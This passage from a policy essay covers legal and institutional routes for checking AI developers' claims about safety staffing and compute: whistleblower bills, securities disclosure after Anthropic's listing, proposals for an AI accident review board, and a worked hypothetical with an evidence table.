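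SB 53 partly addresses this problem by protecting employees who reasonably believe that their company has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. But a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who thinks an understaffed team will miss smaller harms doesn't meet this test.

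The law also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and removed protection for contractors. A safety researcher may qualify but know only what resources the team requested. The engineer who runs the computing cluster could prove a claim about resources from its logs but may not qualify, and would then have to rely on general laws that mostly protect reports of illegal conduct.

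The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be broader. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Its definition of a violation includes failing to respond appropriately to such a danger, which could plausibly cover refusing a safety team the staff it needed. Workers would need only to reasonably believe what they reported, and employers couldn't use contracts signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration.

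In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues considered it the proposal's best chance of a vote. Neither version appears to have become law by early December, and it is unclear whether the final defence bill will include the amendment.

### What Anthropic's stock listing adds

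Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, and its shares began trading in November. It now has to publish regular financial reports, which its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify. The reports will include its research spending and, if material to investors, its total number of employees. No securities rule requires it to report safety spending or staff separately.

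The listing still makes safety claims easier to test, because Anthropic has to disclose much more and investors can sue if it misleads them. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a false or misleading prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Investors suing over later statements generally have to show intent or recklessness. In either case, the misleading statement must be important to investors. Anthropic presents itself as a company focused on safety, so a false claim about its safety teams might well meet that test. A similar suit against Alphabet or Meta could be harder to pursue, because AI safety is a smaller part of their much larger businesses.

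Investors usually can't get discovery while a judge considers whether to dismiss their suit, so they need strong evidence at the start, often from a former employee. The SEC can issue subpoenas before suing. The rules against defrauding investors also apply to private companies that sell shares, and in 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with fraud. It could therefore investigate whether OpenAI misled investors, but it would have fewer public statements to compare with the company's records than for a listed company.

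Anthropic's legal form also gives its shareholders an unusual right to sue its directors. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. While the company is private, shareholders need 2% of the shares to sue over that duty. Once it is listed, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many investment funds will meet the lower threshold. They would still have to persuade a judge that the directors failed to balance the two aims, and a small safety budget might not prove that if the directors had discussed it carefully.

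Delaware's section 220, which Boeing's shareholders used to inspect company records, also covers private Delaware companies, including OpenAI's main business, but in practice it helps outsiders much less at private companies. These have few shareholders, and those who hope to invest again may not want a dispute with the company. Employees with options or unvested shares don't yet count as shareholders, and start-ups often ask employees who do hold shares to waive their inspection rights. The 2025 amendment would also keep shareholders from inspecting most computing logs.

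### Proposals for an AI accident investigator

AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena records and witnesses to find out why a plane crashed. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation. METR investigated the attack only because OpenAI agreed, and it examined only the questions OpenAI accepted.

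In September 2026, a group of experts called for a new federal agency to investigate such incidents (Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*, 2026). In November, members of both parties in Congress proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). It is unclear whether that board would have subpoena power.

The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared would instead create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three in Hashim's view, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the regulator require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". That could become a staffing requirement, which the evaluators would be well placed to check. But most of the act would not take effect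 for 18 months. A serious accident would also raise questions about the regulator's own decisions, as the 737 MAX crashes did for the FAA.

The United States recently tried a review board for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it began work in the Department of Homeland Security in 2022, with members from government and industry but no subpoena power. Its best-known investigation examined how hackers linked to China read US officials' email through Microsoft's systems. The report came out in April 2024, less than eight months after the department announced the review.

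Although Microsoft cooperated, the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the company's culture had given too low a priority to investment in security. It also criticised Microsoft for not correcting an inaccurate public explanation of the intrusion until the board had repeatedly asked about it. The finding on investment is stronger than anything the National Transportation Safety Board found about Boeing's staffing, but the review board did not support it with a detailed account of Microsoft's security budget or headcount.

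Microsoft, like Morton Thiokol after Challenger, sold a great deal to the government and so had good commercial reasons to cooperate. A board without subpoena power might get much less cooperation from a developer that cared less about federal contracts. The board also had little protection from politics, because Congress had not created it by statute and the department could end its work without a vote in Congress. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign, against American telephone companies. An AI board would be better protected if Congress established it by law and gave its members fixed terms.

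One objection to an AI board is that a thorough report could reveal trade secrets or show attackers how to get past a company's defences. But accident investigators already deal with confidential designs, and the Columbia board let a few members of Congress read statements that the public couldn't see. An AI board could withhold technical details and still publish the number of people on a monitoring team, which would be of little use to attackers.

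Finding enough expertise would be harder. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers or own shares in them. METR's three investigators relied on an OpenAI model to help read the agents' transcripts. An AI board could enlist companies' experts, as the safety board does, but it would need well-paid staff of its own to notice when those experts were steering it.

Critics can also object that nobody agrees on what counts as an AI accident. Aviation rules define an accident by death, serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. A similar definition would exclude Anthropic's visa applications, none of which the State Department processed, and perhaps the Hugging Face attack. A broader one could overwhelm a small board with trivial cases. The best answer is probably to require reports of a wide range of incidents and let the board choose which to investigate.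 It would need the budget to investigate more than one or two at a time.

Even a good accident investigation board would hear only some insider claims, because it could not take up a safety team's complaint about a shortage of resources until an accident had happened.

### Testing a claim about computing power

Suppose a private American developer publicly promised its safety team 10% of the computing power it had secured by 1 January. Its contracts covered 50,000 chips, so the team expected to use an average of 5,000 over the year. The team says it got 1,000, a fifth of what the company promised. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's Superalignment researchers made a similar complaint.

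The company replies that 20,000 of the chips arrived a year late, so the team's share should have been 10% of 30,000, or 3,000. It adds that other teams used another 1,000 chips for safety testing. By its count, safety work received 2,000 of the 3,000 chips, or two-thirds of what it had promised. Both sides could be honest and working from the same logs.

An investigator would need five kinds of evidence to resolve this. The table lists a promising way to get each. The wait times are rough guesses, based partly on how long earlier inquiries took.

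| Evidence | What it would show | Who could get it, and on what ground | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal plans and board minutes | What "secured" meant and which teams the promise covered | A shareholder of a Delaware company, for minutes and board papers, by showing a credible basis to suspect mismanagement | A reply in five business days, but months if the company refuses |
| Contracts and delivery records | How many chips the company had, and when | The FTC, under section 6(b), from the developer or its suppliers | One to three months |
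| Computing logs and team lists | How much each team used | The EU's AI Office, to check the code's commitment on resources | One to three months |
| Requests for more chips, and the replies | Whether managers knew of the shortage and refused to fix it | California's attorney general, to investigate a misleading public promise | Two months or more |
| Sworn testimony from managers | Why they refused | The FTC, California's attorney general or a congressional committee, by subpoena | Several months, and longer if a witness goes to court |

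California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has the best combination of powers because he can demand all five without waiting for a lawsuit. But a subpoena doesn't guarantee quick results. Bonta was still accusing OpenAI of stonewalling almost seven weeks after serving one. A congressional committee could also seek all five and publish what it found, but the incoming Democrats will need time to organise their committees.

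Much would depend on exactly what the company said and to whom. If managers made the promise only to the team, the attorney general would have trouble arguing that it misled the public. The FTC could still order a report, and the AI Office could still ask whether the team's resources were appropriate. If the company had repeated the promise to investors, the SEC could also investigate, though it might take years and never publish a conclusion.

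Someone should also ask the company to preserve its logs before arguing about who may read them. Boeing kept factory video for only 30 days, and a developer might routinely delete old records of computing jobs. If a team complains a year later, only monthly totals may remain, without the details needed to separate its work from everyone else's.
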